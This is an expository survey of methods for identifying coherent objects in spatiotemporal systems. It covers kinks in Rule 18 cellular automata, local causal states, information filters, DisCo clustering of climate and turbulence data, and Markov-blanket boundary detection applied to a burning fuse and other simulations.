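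All the randomness comes from the starting row. *Predicting Non-linear Cellular Automata Quickly by Decomposing Them into Linear Ones* (1997) proves that a parallel computer given that row could find a single kink's later position in a number of stages that grows only logarithmically with problem size. Influence runs only from the background to the kink. Sabrié and Törmä note that inserting one extra 0 in a lone kink's gap erases the kink without changing how the background evolves. The lengthened row then follows Rule 90.

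Between steps 3 and 4 in the table, each end of the kink jumps three cells, faster than any influence can travel. An even gap between two 1s shows only that the alternation slips somewhere between them. The ends jump because that range is wider at step 4, not because a signal travels that far. The kink passes the overlap test for persistence, because cells 9 and 10 belong to it at both steps, but fails the lightcone test. Rupe and Crutchfield's local causal states can't describe such jumps because they are built from lightcones. Once Rupe and Crutchfield limited the growth of the gaps to one cell per step on each side, the two methods agreed closely on where the kinks were.

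### What happens when two kinks meet

Two kinks that meet destroy each other. Suppose a row contains 001101100, which has two kinks of the form 11. The next row has 1000001 beneath it, which contains no kink because the number of 0s between the 1s is odd. At the first kink, the 1s switch from one set of alternate cells to the other, and at the second they switch back, so no mismatch remains once the space between the kinks has gone. In Rule 54, by contrast, two γ particles that collide head-on leave a β.

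Rule 18 never creates kinks, but changing a cell from outside can. Changing a fixed 0 to a 1 within a stretch of background creates two kinks, one on each side of the new 1, because it puts a 1 among cells that should all be 0. Changing a free cell creates no kinks.

Kinks disappear in pairs, so in a row with finitely many 1s their number stays odd or stays even, unless the row dies out completely. Such a row eventually has at most one kink. On long random rows, the kinks wander and annihilate when they meet, so they gradually thin out. For independent walkers, the theoretical density is 1/√(8πDt) per cell, which gives about 280 kinks among 100,000 cells after 10,000 steps. Hanson and Crutchfield followed a random row of that length for 100,000 steps and found that the density fell as t to the power −0.49 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1/2.

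Nobody had proved this law when Sabrié and Törmä wrote their paper. They found an error in an earlier proof of the weaker claim that the density tends to zero. The proof for a single kink doesn't prove this law, because a collision disturbs the background through which the remaining kinks move.

### The cost of finding a hidden background

Rupe and Crutchfield needed lightcones three steps deep in both directions for Rule 110, but eight steps back and three forward for Rule 18. The blank triangles explain much of the difference. To tell a fixed 0 from a free cell that happens to hold 0, an observer must find a 1 in the past lightcone, since any 1 shows which cells are free. In a random stretch of domain, the past lightcone is blank for about 9 per cent of cells at a depth of three steps, and for about 0.3 per cent at eight. A blank lightcone gives a forecast that blends those of A and B,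 so it matches neither label.

The demand for memory and data grows with the number of different past lightcones that can occur, which depends on the length of their oldest row:

| Steps back | Cells in the past lightcone | Most that can differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 128 |
| 8 | 81 | 131,072 |
| 10 | 121 | 2,097,152 |

Only some of these occur within a domain, but the contrast between explicit and hidden symmetry remains. Rule 110's domain has 14 different past lightcones, and an observer sees each one repeatedly. Rule 18's domain has 767 at a depth of eight steps, all of which must be sorted into two states.

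The table's ten-step row is for Rule 22, under which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the three cells in its neighbourhood is 1. Even in a pure domain field, the raw values show no obvious symmetry. When Rupe and Crutchfield used lightcones reaching ten steps back and four forward, the labels repeated every four cells and every four steps. The eight local causal states formed two tilings of four that alternated at each step, as in Rule 54's domain, where three steps each way were enough. There are more than twice as many possible ten-step past lightcones as there are points in a field of 1,000 cells and 1,000 steps, so a field of that size could not contain them all. *Long-Range Effects in Elementary Cellular Automaton* reports that Rule 22's patterns look fairly simple but contain subtle correlations over very long distances, which is another reason to expect difficulty with this rule.

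Identifying the background isn't always enough to isolate the objects. In Rule 54, every cell without a domain label belongs to a particle or a collision once the early disorder has passed. In Rule 18, Rupe and Crutchfield found that other states besides the kinks remained after they removed the domain labels. To isolate the kinks, they had to pick out the remaining states that were localized and persistent. They left the explanation for the other states to later work, but blank lightcones may be part of it.

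### Does the object belong to the observer?

A kink is made of the same 0s and 1s as everything around it. The pair 11 counts as an object only because the background cannot contain it. In a random starting row, two-thirds of the gaps between successive 1s are even, so the definition of a kink is met almost everywhere and doesn't pick out distinct objects. Kinks become distinct as some annihilate and stretches of background form between the rest. Conversely, *Randomized Cellular Automata* (2007) reports that randomly rewiring the connections between Rule 18's cells produces more and more defects, including kinds that the ordinary rule lacks, until the background is gone.

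A poor choice of description can create objects, and one might conclude that the kink also belongs to the observer's model and not to the automaton. Hanson and Crutchfield considered an observer who keeps only every second cell and every second step of a Rule 18 field. The observer sees fluctuating patterns where the kept cells are the free ones, and only 0s where they are the fixed ones. The patterns are stretches of ordinary domain between kinks, but they look like isolated blobs moving over an empty background, which might suggest that the rule can perform elaborate computations.

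Their detector also affected the recorded moves. It scanned each row from left to right and marked the 1 at the right-hand end of the kink, so every recorded move to the right was followed by one to the left. This is the restriction on 1s in the Golden Mean Process, and it came from the direction of the scan.

Prediction determines which description to use. Local causal states are unique, so the lightcones and the probability distribution over fields together fix the labels. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2023) contrasts this with describing a system through templates chosen in advance, such as sine waves. The blobs fail the prediction test because their seemingly empty background groups together cells with different futures.

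This answers the objection that kinks are a matter of taste, but only under substantial conditions. Suppose the free cells in the starting row hold 1 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. The next value of a fixed cell beside a free 0 is then 1 with probability 1/4, and beside a free 1 with probability 3/4. The value of a free cell now helps with prediction, so 0 and 1 get different labels, and the first row no longer has a chessboard of labels. The lookup table hasn't changed, and the same row can occur under either distribution. An observer can't tell from a single field which distribution produced it, and so has to make an assumption about the distribution before the labels, and the kinks defined by them, are determined.

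## Storms and spiral waves: finding structures in measured fields

Investigators worked out the domains of Rules 54 and 18 one rule at a time, using machines that read a row of cells from left to right. A two-dimensional grid has no natural reading order, and a film of clouds has no lookup table that gives each cell's next state. In *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005) therefore looked for filters that would work unchanged on any cellular automaton, in any number of dimensions. They tested the two-dimensional case on a grid full of spiral waves.

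The spirals form in a cyclic cellular automaton, a simple model of media that carry waves of activity, such as heart muscle. Each cell has one of four colours, numbered 0 to 3, and eight neighbours. A cell advances to the next colour, with 0 following 3, if at least two of its neighbours already have that colour. Otherwise it keeps its colour.

Suppose the columns of the grid are coloured 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on from left to right. Every cell then has three neighbours of the next colour on its right, so every column advances by one colour and the pattern moves one cell to the left. This produces a travelling wave, although each cell only cycles through the four colours. From a random start, rotating spirals grow around small cores until they fill the grid, and disordered walls form where the waves of neighbouring spirals meet.

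### Sensitivity and complexity

The first filter, local sensitivity, measures how much a small change at a point alters what follows. One replaces a patch of cells around the point with each alternative pattern, runs the automaton for a few steps, and counts the cells that differ from the undisturbed run. Dividing each count by the number of cells the change could have reached, and averaging the results, gives a score between 0 and 1. The calculation is slow because a three-by-three patch of four-coloured cells has 262,143 alternatives to its present pattern. It also requires a system that can be rerun with changes, which rules out most real data. But unlike local causal states, local sensitivity shows the effects of interventions.

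Local statistical complexity, the second filter, needs only observations. After labelling each point with its local causal state, one scores the point by how rare that state is:

C(r, t) = −log₂ Pr(state at (r, t))

A state that occurs at one point in eight scores 3 bits, and a state that occurs at one point in 1,000 scores about 10. In a Rule 54 field that is almost all domain, the eight domain states therefore score about 3 bits each, and the rarer states inside the particles score higher. The score at each point depends on the whole field, so the contrast is weaker early in a run, when particles are still common.

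Both filters picked out the structures in the spiral field, but ranked them differently. Sensitivity was highest at the spiral cores, lower in the regular waves and lowest at the walls. Complexity was highest at the walls, then at the cores, and lowest in the waves. Shalizi (2005), in *Our New Filtering Techniques Are Unstoppable!*, explains the difference. Waves that are out of step meet at a wall, so predicting a cell there takes a lot of information about the past. But the waves arriving from the cores soon erase any change made to a wall, while a change to a core disrupts its entire spiral.

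Shalizi had expected the two scores to correlate strongly, but their correlation was −0.006. The team also built a measure by hand, as is traditional in statistical physics, by working out the local direction of wave travel and scoring points where it changes abruptly. Complexity had a correlation of 0.69 with this measure, although the measure uses only the present grid and complexity uses the past.

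Sensitivity can also show which structures drive the others. In Rule 146, the walls between domains wander, as the kinks do in Rule 18. The walls appear as pale tracks of low sensitivity because the domains on either side determine their motion. Perturbing the walls would therefore have little effect on the system, even though they are conspicuous.

### Particles as carriers of information

Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, score a cell by how much one neighbour's present value improves the prediction of the cell's next value, for a predictor that already knows the cell's own past:

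t = log₂ [Pr(next value | own past, neighbour) / Pr(next value | own past)]

A "complete" version also gives both predictors the cell's other neighbour. At one point on a right-moving particle in Rule 110, a predictor given the cell's last six values and its right-hand neighbour assigned the actual next value a probability of 0.038. Adding the left-hand neighbour raised this to 1, so the score was 4.7 bits. At background points with the same history, the probability was already 0.96 without the left-hand neighbour, so adding it contributed about 0.06 bits.

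Lizier and colleagues applied the measure to runs of 10,000 cells over 600 steps. The strongest transfers lay along the moving particles in Rule 110 and the kinks in Rule 18. This result gave the first quantitative support for the common idea that particles carry information across a cellular automaton. The kinks appeared one cell wide because a single cell is enough to show that one stretch of background has advanced into another.

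This filter misses objects that stand still. When Lizier and colleagues extended the known past to 16 values, a stationary particle in Rule 110 disappeared from the map because its cells repeat, so their values can be predicted from their own past. Rule 54's α and β particles should disappear for the same reason. An agent that tracked an object with this filter alone would lose the object whenever it stopped.

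### What a score leaves out

*A Physics-Based Approach to Unsupervised Discovery of Coherent Structures in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Rupe, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2017) calls local statistical complexity a "qualitative filtering tool" that helps a viewer recognize structures but can produce false positives and false negatives. In the paper's example, Rule 54, the complexity scores make the particles visible against the domain but do not separate the four kinds of particle, whereas the state labels let each kind have its own colour. Rupe and Crutchfield repeat the objection in their 2018 paper.

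The score depends only on a state's probability, not on which state it is. Rule 54 is symmetric between left and right, so γ⁺ and γ⁻ particles are equally common from random starting rows, and matching states inside them get the same score. A viewer can tell the two apart by the slant of their tracks, but then the viewer is doing the classifying. A rare accident can also score as highly as a lasting object.

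Shalizi and colleagues left open whether causal states could yield general definitions of "domain" and "particle", and did not claim to define kinds of object themselves. Rupe and Crutchfield's later definition of a coherent structure is one answer. The objection applies less well to Lizier's filter, which produces a separate map for each direction and so distinguishes a γ⁺ from a γ⁻. Rupe and Crutchfield also doubt such filters because critics have questioned whether measures of this kind track the flow of information.

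### Clustering lightcones of real numbers

Temperatures and wind speeds are real numbers, so no lightcone ever recurs exactly, and an investigator can't count what usually follows it. Rupe, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DisCo*, deal with this by grouping lightcones that are nearly alike, following a method that Georg Goerg and Shalizi had developed. For a film or simulation on a two-dimensional grid, the procedure has six steps:

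1. For every point, list the values in its past lightcone, back to a chosen depth, and in its future lightcone. The layer d steps away is a square of (2dc + 1)² cells, where c is the assumed speed in cells per step. With c = 1, a past lightcone has 84 values at a depth of three steps and 4,495 at fourteen.
2. Choose a distance between lightcones. DisCo uses the square root of the summed squared differences, with a weight on each that shrinks exponentially for cells further from the present point.
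3. Cluster the past lightcones with K-Means. This algorithm places K centres, assigns each lightcone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Cluster the future lightcones separately in the same way.
4. For each past cluster, count how often each future cluster goes with it.
5. Merge past clusters if a standard significance test finds no difference between their counts. The merged groups are the approximate local causal states.
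6. Label every point with the group to which its past lightcone belongs.

The user chooses which physical quantities to include, how to weight them, the depths, the speed, the rate at which the weights shrink, the numbers of clusters and the significance level. The uniqueness of exact causal states doesn't extend to this approximation. Rupe and colleagues report in DisCo that essentially all settings gave a physically valid decomposition, and that different settings brought out structures of different sizes. They regard this as an advantage for fluids, which have structure at many scales. But it also means the data alone don't determine where one object ends and the next begins.

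The third step is especially important for two reasons. The fifth step can merge clusters but never split them, so if K-Means puts two lightcones with different futures into one cluster, they stay together. The number of past clusters is also an upper limit on the number of states.

DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clumps of any shape without needing the number of clusters in advance, performed worse than the DisCo team had expected. On turbulence data, no setting isolated the vortices, and on climate data it usually treated most points as noise or put them all in one cluster. The lightcones apparently form a continuum without clear gaps, and K-Means cuts it into roughly even pieces, so the edge of a labelled object may reflect where the algorithm happened to cut.

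### Turbulence and Jupiter's clouds

The DisCo team first tried the method on a simulation of two-dimensional turbulence, recorded as vorticity, the local rate of rotation. They compared the labels by eye with the results of two established methods that follow moving fluid. The labels marked the vortices that both methods found, others that only one found, and some that neither found. The team could not check the extra ones, because fluid dynamics has no generally accepted rigorous definition of a vortex.

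Rupe, Kashinath and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Extreme Weather Events Using Universal Representations of Emergent Organization*, tested their method numerically on two-dimensional turbulence with no new stirring. In such turbulence, vortices that spin the same way merge in pairs, and their number falls over time as t to the power −ν. Earlier studies, which identified vortices by shape and by thresholds on vorticity, put ν between 0.71 and 0.75. Rupe and colleagues ignored the direction of spin, obtained one label each for vortex cores, their surroundings and the background, and counted the separate cores at each time. The counts closely followed a power law, but with ν ≈ 0.91. With that exponent, about 12 per cent of the vortices remain when the elapsed time grows tenfold, compared with 18 to 20 per cent for the accepted values.

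The excess came from a few vortices whose cores changed to the background label without merging with anything. This error is serious for a goal that refers to one particular vortex, because an agent relying on the labels would conclude that the vortex no longer existed.

The settings show how little the predictive part of the method contributed here:

| Experiment | Steps back / forward | Speed (cells per step) | Past / future clusters | Decay rate |
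|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex count | 14 / 2 | 1 | 3 / 25 | 0.25 |
| Hurricane tracker | 16 / 3 | 1 | 24 / 50 | 1.0 |
| General extreme weather | 6 / 3 | 2 | 14 / 20 | 0.5 |

In the vortex experiment, the method started with three clusters of pasts and ended with three labels, so the fifth step merged nothing. The labels are the groups that K-Means formed from similar pasts. Comparing futures confirmed that the groups differ but didn't change any boundary. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clustering short histories can find vortices, but weak evidence for defining objects by what they predict.

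Only the Jupiter data set comes directly from observation. The Cassini spacecraft filmed the planet's clouds over ten days, and the DisCo team analysed the brightness of the images. The labels clearly outlined four of the small vortices known as the "string of pearls", but captured the Great Red Spot less cleanly. Boundaries between labels also ran along the jet streams that separate the cloud bands. In the 2023 study, a speed of four cells per step produced little more than the broad bands. Giving less weight to distant cells revealed the pearls, with every other setting unchanged.

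### Hurricanes and atmospheric rivers

The weather data come from CAM5.1, a global climate model with output every three hours on a grid of 1,152 by 768 points. The aim was to find hurricanes and atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. Climate scientists usually detect these with hand-set thresholds. Neural networks trained for the task largely learn to reproduce those thresholds, because there are no agreed correct answers to train on.

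DisCo showed that the computation was feasible. Each value belongs to the lightcones of many points, so extracting the lightcones turned 580 gigabytes of climate data into 89.5 terabytes. A supercomputer processed them in 6.6 minutes on 1,024 nodes, sorting about 70 billion lightcones into eight clusters. But using water vapour alone and lightcones three steps deep, the team saw only traces of cyclones and atmospheric rivers in the labels and could not isolate either.

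In the 2023 study, Rupe and colleagues analysed three months of the model's output, using the horizontal transport of water vapour, which combines moisture with wind. They looked for labels that seemed to occur almost only where there was a hurricane, and highlighted them to make a hurricane tracker. The algorithm drew the regions, but people decided which ones were hurricanes, and the evidence for the match is visual. No set of labels was unique to atmospheric rivers.

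A second analysis, which entered vapour and two components of wind separately, produced a single background label. The team called every other label extreme weather. These labels covered 82 per cent of the points that TECA, a standard threshold-based program, had marked as a hurricane or an atmospheric river. They also covered more of the heaviest rainfall than TECA did, although neither method used rainfall data:

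| Rainfall events | Share at non-background labels | Share at TECA detections |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest 10% | 45.0% | 11.0% |
| Heaviest 1% | 58.1% | 27.3% |
| Heaviest 0.1% | 75.3% | 21.8% |

The rise from 45 to 75 per cent in the middle column is evidence of a real connection between the labels and rain, because unrelated labels would show the same share in every row. But Rupe and colleagues don't report how much of the map their extreme-weather labels cover, so we can't tell how selective the labels are. Labels spread over three-quarters of the globe would include about three-quarters of any set of events by chance. The 82 per cent figure has the same problem. TECA is also a weak comparison in the tropics, because it deliberately ignores possible atmospheric rivers there. And a category that contains hurricanes, atmospheric rivers and unidentified structures doesn't distinguish between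 them, which is the fault Rupe and Crutchfield found in complexity scores.

The settings depart from the theory in a more basic way, because the lightcones leave out much of what could have influenced a point. The hurricane tracker assumed that influence travels one grid cell per three-hour step, which near the equator is at most about 12 km/h. Hurricane winds blow at 119 km/h or more, so air can arrive from far outside the lightcone between one record and the next. The tracker's decay rate also gives a value from five steps earlier less than 1 per cent of the weight of the present value. Shalizi's proof that local causal states predict optimally therefore doesn't cover these labels, although they may still be useful categories.

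Pooling lightcones from the whole globe also assumes that the same past has the same likely future everywhere. But the effect of the Earth's rotation on winds varies with latitude, and mountains and coasts are fixed in place. *M-CaStLe*, a method described in *Tracing the space-time causal origins of Earth system extremes* (2026), pools local neighbourhoods in a similar way to find which nearby variables influence a point, rather than to outline objects. With a neighbourhood of radius one, 20 time steps on a grid of 100 by 100 points yield 192,080 samples, far more than one sample per time step. The paper describes its assumption of uniform local influence as an approximation that depends on choosing suitable regions and periods, a choice that a global analysis does not make.

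Rupe and colleagues also repeated the analysis on a grid with cells four times as wide. The map looked much the same, but they caution that the labels from the two runs do not correspond. Only the distinction between background and everything else held across both runs. A goal defined by a particular label would therefore have to be redefined even if only the resolution changed.

Rupe and Crutchfield (2020), in *Spacetime Autoencoders Using Local Causal States*, suggest a test closer to the definition. They estimated how the labels at one time step determine the probabilities of the labels at the next, ran the labels forward, and converted them back into a forecast of the original field. Their preliminary trial used a row of 20,000 coupled cells with real-number values, training on 200 steps and forecasting the next 100. The weather study includes no such forecast, although the labels are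 supposed to be meaningful because they predict well.

### Following the material or following the pattern

Many fluid dynamicists define a structure by its material. They imagine tracers, particles that drift with the fluid. This view is called Lagrangian, while the Eulerian view describes the flow at fixed points. George Haller's Lagrangian coherent structures are the surfaces of moving fluid that most strongly attract, repel or shear the fluid around them. They include the boundaries of vortices, the cores of jets and the long tendrils that separate streams.

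Gary Froyland and others use a transfer operator, which converts the distribution of tracers at one time into their distribution at a later time. It can be approximated by dividing the fluid into boxes and recording, in a matrix, the fraction of tracers from each box that end up in each box. A region is almost invariant if nearly all its tracers are still inside it later, and such regions correspond to eigenvectors of the matrix with eigenvalues just below 1. Coherent sets extend this idea to structures that move. They are pairs of regions, A at the start and B at the end, such that a tracer from A almost certainly finishes in B. Rupe and Crutchfield describe an application to the oceans in which six coherent sets matched the major gyres, which are large circulating currents, with a few tracers crossing between sets near the southern tip of South America. A recent extension allows for structures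 that form and break up.

A coherent set can therefore move to new places, as a glider does, but it must take most of its material along, whereas a wave leaves its material behind. Suppose someone claps once at the end of a long pipe full of still air. One second later, the pulse of pressure is about 340 metres away, but the air that first carried it has hardly moved. If A is the stretch of pipe the pulse occupied at the start and B is the stretch it occupies now, no tracer has gone from A to B, so the pair isn't a coherent set. Every stretch of pipe has kept its own air, so the pulse can't be identified from the movement of the tracers.

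With local causal states based on pressure, the same pulse can count as an object, because it is a localized departure from a uniform background and persists as it moves. But this depends on c, the speed the user assumes when defining the lightcones. The 2023 study recommends setting c to the highest speed of the flow, so that a lightcone contains every path a tracer could have taken, and calls the result a Lagrangian lightcone. Sound usually travels much faster than the flow, so with this setting nothing in a point's past lightcone would show the pulse approaching, and the pulse would move too fast to meet the condition for persistence.

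The reverse case is a patch of water drifting in a uniform current. Tracers released in the patch stay together, so a material method can follow it once someone has specified it. But velocity and pressure data don't distinguish the patch from the water around it, so a method based on local causal states would label it as background.

The approaches mostly agree in two-dimensional turbulence, because a vortex keeps its fluid and the material and the pattern travel together. The visual comparisons in DisCo therefore provide little evidence about objects that replace their material. A hurricane is such an object, since it draws in air near the sea surface and expels it at high altitude. A coherent set calculated over a few hours may contain much of the storm, but one calculated over a week would follow air that had long since left it.

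## A burning fuse: a boundary that moves through its material

When someone lights a fuse, a small hot zone travels from one end to the other. Each stretch of the fuse is cold, then burning, then ash, so the material in the flame keeps changing. Computational mechanics would start with the background and define the flame as a departure from it. Another line of research starts with the boundary between an object and its surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm and tries it on a simulated fuse.

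### The Markov blanket

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for reasoning about networks of uncertain variables. Suppose an investigator divides a system's variables into an inside z, a boundary b and an environment s. The boundary is a Markov blanket for the inside if

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

The left side is the joint probability of the environment and the inside, given the boundary. If it equals the product on the right, the environment and the inside provide no information about each other to someone who already knows the boundary.

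In a network with arrows from causes to effects, a variable's smallest blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes are included because two causes of a known effect carry information about each other. For example, if a room has warmed up and the heater was off, the heat came from somewhere else. In an elementary cellular automaton, the blanket of one cell at one moment has ten members: the three cells that determine it, the three cells it helps to determine, and the four other cells, two on each side, that help to determine those three.

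For systems that change continuously, Beck and Ramstead use three equations:

- ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + η_s
- db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + η_b
- dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + η_z

Each f is a rule of change, and the η terms are independent noise. The inside and the environment don't appear in each other's equations, so all influence between them passes through the boundary. Beck and Ramstead conclude that the blanket formula holds for whole histories, because the boundary's history acts as a known force on two separate systems. They add that the formula usually fails for the state at a single moment.

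The conclusion for histories doesn't follow in general. The second equation lets a boundary variable respond to both sides at once, so the inside and the environment are both causes of a known effect. Suppose the boundary is a single point on the fuse, and it warms sharply while the inside next to it is cold. The heat probably came from the environment, so the inside is informative about the environment even to someone who knows the boundary's entire history. Treating the boundary as a known force would be correct if someone controlled its temperature from outside, but not if they only observed it. A boundary two points thick solves the problem, because each of its points then touches only one side. Without some such condition, the equations guarantee only that the two sides don't directly influence each other, which is weaker than the formula but may be enough for finding objects.

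### Why fixed blankets exclude flames

Karl Friston's free energy principle turned Markov blankets into a theory of objects. It is a mathematical framework that describes persistent systems as if they inferred the causes of what affects them, and it defines a thing as a set of states with a Markov blanket around it. Friston originally required the blanket to keep the same components, and concluded that a candle flame has no blanket because its particles are in constant flux. In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) denied that the principle is as general as its supporters claim, and flames became a standard counterexample. Living bodies are a more serious counterexample because the principle was meant to explain them, and they also replace their material, including their cell membranes.

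Defining a thing by a fixed blanket also admits too much. If we number the points along a fuse, we can take points 40 to 60 as the inside and the two points on either side of them as the boundary. This division works before the fuse is lit, while it burns and after it has gone out. The definition therefore counts an arbitrary piece of fuse as a thing, but not the flame that passes through it.

Beck and Ramstead show in a calculation how a boundary can move. Let y_b(t) be the place where burnt fuse meets unburnt fuse at time t, and require the temperature there to equal the ignition temperature. They then apply maximum caliber, a principle that considers every probability distribution over histories that meets the requirement and selects the one closest to the known physics. The most probable temperature T satisfies

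∂T/∂t − ∂²T/∂y² + hT = σ²λ(t) δ(y − y_b(t))

The left side describes heat that spreads along the fuse and escapes at a rate set by h. On the right, δ is zero everywhere except at the boundary, so the only source of heat is a point that moves with the flame. The multiplier λ(t) sets the strength of this source, and σ² measures how far temperatures may deviate from the ordinary heat equation. The flame's definition stays the same while the boundary y_b(t) moves to new material at each instant.

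However, the investigator has to choose what y_b(t) marks, and this is much harder when boundaries can move. Every cell of an automaton has a blanket at every moment, so having one isn't enough to make something an object. A fuse with 200 points and three possible labels per point has about 10⁹⁵ labellings if the labels are fixed, and about 10⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ if they can change at each of 800 time steps. Most of these labellings aren't blankets, but the definition doesn't determine which of the rest to choose. Beck and Ramstead therefore also use Occam's razor and look for the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. Other methods choose the boundary that minimizes a measure of information.

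### Labels that change with time

The algorithm labels each element, such as a point on the fuse, as environment (S), boundary (B) or inside (Z). Labels can change from one time step to the next, but never directly between S and Z. As a flame passes a point, the point's label should therefore go from S to B to Z, then back through B to S.

A few large-scale variables drive all the elements. For a single object, the model has three parts:

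1. (s′, b′, z′) = A(s, b, z) + B + noise
2. ω_i′ ~ Categorical(Tω_i)
3. y_i ~ Normal(C(s, b, z) + D, Σ), with C, D and Σ chosen by the label ω_i

In the first line, s, b and z are now short lists of numbers that summarise the environment, the boundary and the inside, and a prime marks the next time step. The matrix A determines how each list affects the others, and B (here not the label) is a constant. The blanket structure consists of two blocks of zeros in A:

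| | From s | From b | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To s** | A_ss | A_sb | 0 |
| **To b** | A_bs | A_bb | A_bz |
| **To z** | 0 | A_zb | A_zz |

In the second line, ω_i is the label of element i, and the matrix T contains the probabilities of moving from one label to another, with zeros for moves between S and Z. In the third line, y_i is what an observer measures at element i, such as its temperature and fuel. C converts the large-scale variables into a predicted measurement, D is a constant offset, and Σ is the size of the noise. C also contains zeros, so the prediction for an element labelled "inside" depends only on z, for one labelled "boundary" only on b, and for one labelled "environment" only on s.

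Each label can have several "roles" with different versions of C and D. A flame's environment needs more than one role because it includes both unburnt fuse and ash, which have very different measurements.

To fit the model, the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels, given the current estimate of the large-scale variables, and estimating those variables, given the labels. It then updates the matrices and starts again. It scores each solution by the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is related to the probability of the data y by

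log p(y) = ELBO + KL

KL measures the gap between the algorithm's approximate answer and the exact Bayesian one. It is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed log p(y). The probability p(y) is an average over all the settings the model allows, which favours simpler models. A model that can produce any of 1,000 data sets equally well gives each a probability of 1/1,000, while one that can produce only ten of them gives each 1/10, so it scores better if one of those ten occurs.

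### The four experiments

Beck and Ramstead applied the algorithm to four simulated systems. They trained it on each complete data set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), repeated this at least ten times, and presented the run with the highest ELBO. They judged the results mainly by whether the labels agreed with human intuition.

In Newton's cradle, five balls hang in a row, just touching. When one swings in from the left, it stops and the ball at the far right swings out. The simulations began with zero, one, two or three balls raised, plus a small random disturbance to every ball. An earlier algorithm with fixed labels found one object centred on the middle ball, whatever the motion. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that briefly gained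 high speed in a collision, so most of the time no ball belonged to it.

The second most common solution made the stationary balls the boundary. A ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other side was the environment. Beck and Ramstead regard both solutions as sensible, because people see the cradle either as a single pendulum or as two groups of balls that interact. But the solutions differ on whether the motion on the left and right belongs to the same object. A goal to preserve "the object" would apply to both sides under the first solution but only one under the second.

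The simulated fuse was a line of slightly irregularly spaced fuel particles, supplied with an oxidizer such as air. A particle ignited when it reached a critical temperature. Beck and Ramstead varied the fuel, the oxidizer and the ignition temperature to produce flames that moved smoothly, pulsed or went out. The algorithm received the fuel, oxidizer and temperature at 200 locations and 800 time points, for 200 flames. It had four numbers for each of s, b and z, and used about seven of its 12 roles.

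In the best run, the method labeled the flame as the inside, the front and back of the burning zone as the boundary, and everything else as the environment. The labels moved with the flame along the fuse, and in one example they disappeared when the flame went out. This is the clearest evidence that the method can follow an object even as all of its material is replaced.

The large-scale variables were less intuitive. The variable for the inside tracked the heat released but correlated only weakly with the flame's position. The environment's variable tracked the position best. An agent that read only the variable assigned to the flame would know how strongly the flame was burning but not where it was.

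Some runs instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object and the zone of heat release as its boundary. Beck and Ramstead call these solutions less sensible and report that they had lower ELBOs. Yet this division closely resembles their own calculation, in which the boundary separates burnt from unburnt fuse. It also describes something real, a burnt region that grows as its edge advances. The higher ELBOs are evidence for treating the flame as the object only with this data set and this family of models.

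**The Lorenz attractor** is a chaotic system in which a point moves through three-dimensional space, circling one of two lobes and switching between them at irregular intervals. The algorithm labelled the point "object" when it was near the left lobe, "environment" when it was near the right one, and "boundary" while it crossed between them. With only one element, nothing could be inside a boundary while something else was outside it. The labels marked phases in the point's motion, and Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as one object that changes its identity. The example also shows that finding all three labels in a data set doesn't establish that it contains a bounded object.

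*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) explicitly uses Markov blankets to find phases, which here are periods when different causal relationships hold among a set of variables. The method worked on synthetic data and IT monitoring records, with linear relationships and two or three kinds of period. It had difficulty at the borders between periods, because information about the blanket is lost there.

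**The simulated cell.** In Particle Lenia, particles attract or repel each other depending on how far apart they are. Beck and Ramstead used a version in which a random mixture forms a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating arms like flagella. They allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus.

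A person watching would probably see one membrane grow arms and one nucleus contract, but the algorithm gave each a new label when its behaviour changed. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching labels as they moved. An agent told to protect whatever had the first membrane's label would have nothing to protect once the arms appeared, even though the membrane was still there.

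All four data sets came from simulations, and Beck and Ramstead don't report how many runs gave each result, so the reliability of the method is unclear. They also warn that this version "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise. In the general model, the probability of a label change depends on the state of the boundary, but they removed this dependence to simplify the calculation, so without new measurements the forecast labels soon drift towards fixed probabilities that don't depend on where the flame is. This is a serious limitation, because Beck and Ramstead justify labels by their predictive value. They point out that calling something a proton lets a physicist predict its behaviour without following the particles inside it.

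### Object types

Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the behaviour of its boundary. Two objects are strongly equivalent if their boundaries have the same probability distribution over whole histories, p(b_τ), where τ indicates a history. They are weakly equivalent if only the long-run statistics of their boundaries match. Suppose one boundary alternates between 0 and 1, while another is set by a fair coin flip at each step. Both are at 1 half the time, so they are weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent because their histories have different distributions.

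The definition does not depend on internal mechanism. If a mechanical thermostat and an electronic one exchange the same heat and signals with a house, they are objects of the same type. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, two agents are equivalent if they respond to the same observations with the same actions. The boundary can be divided into sensory variables o, which affect the inside, and active variables a, which affect the environment. The history distribution then gives these responses as p(a_t | o_<t), the probability of each action given earlier observations.

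It also gives the environment's responses to the object, so an object's type depends partly on where it is. Moving the thermostat to a draughtier house could change its type without changing anything inside it.

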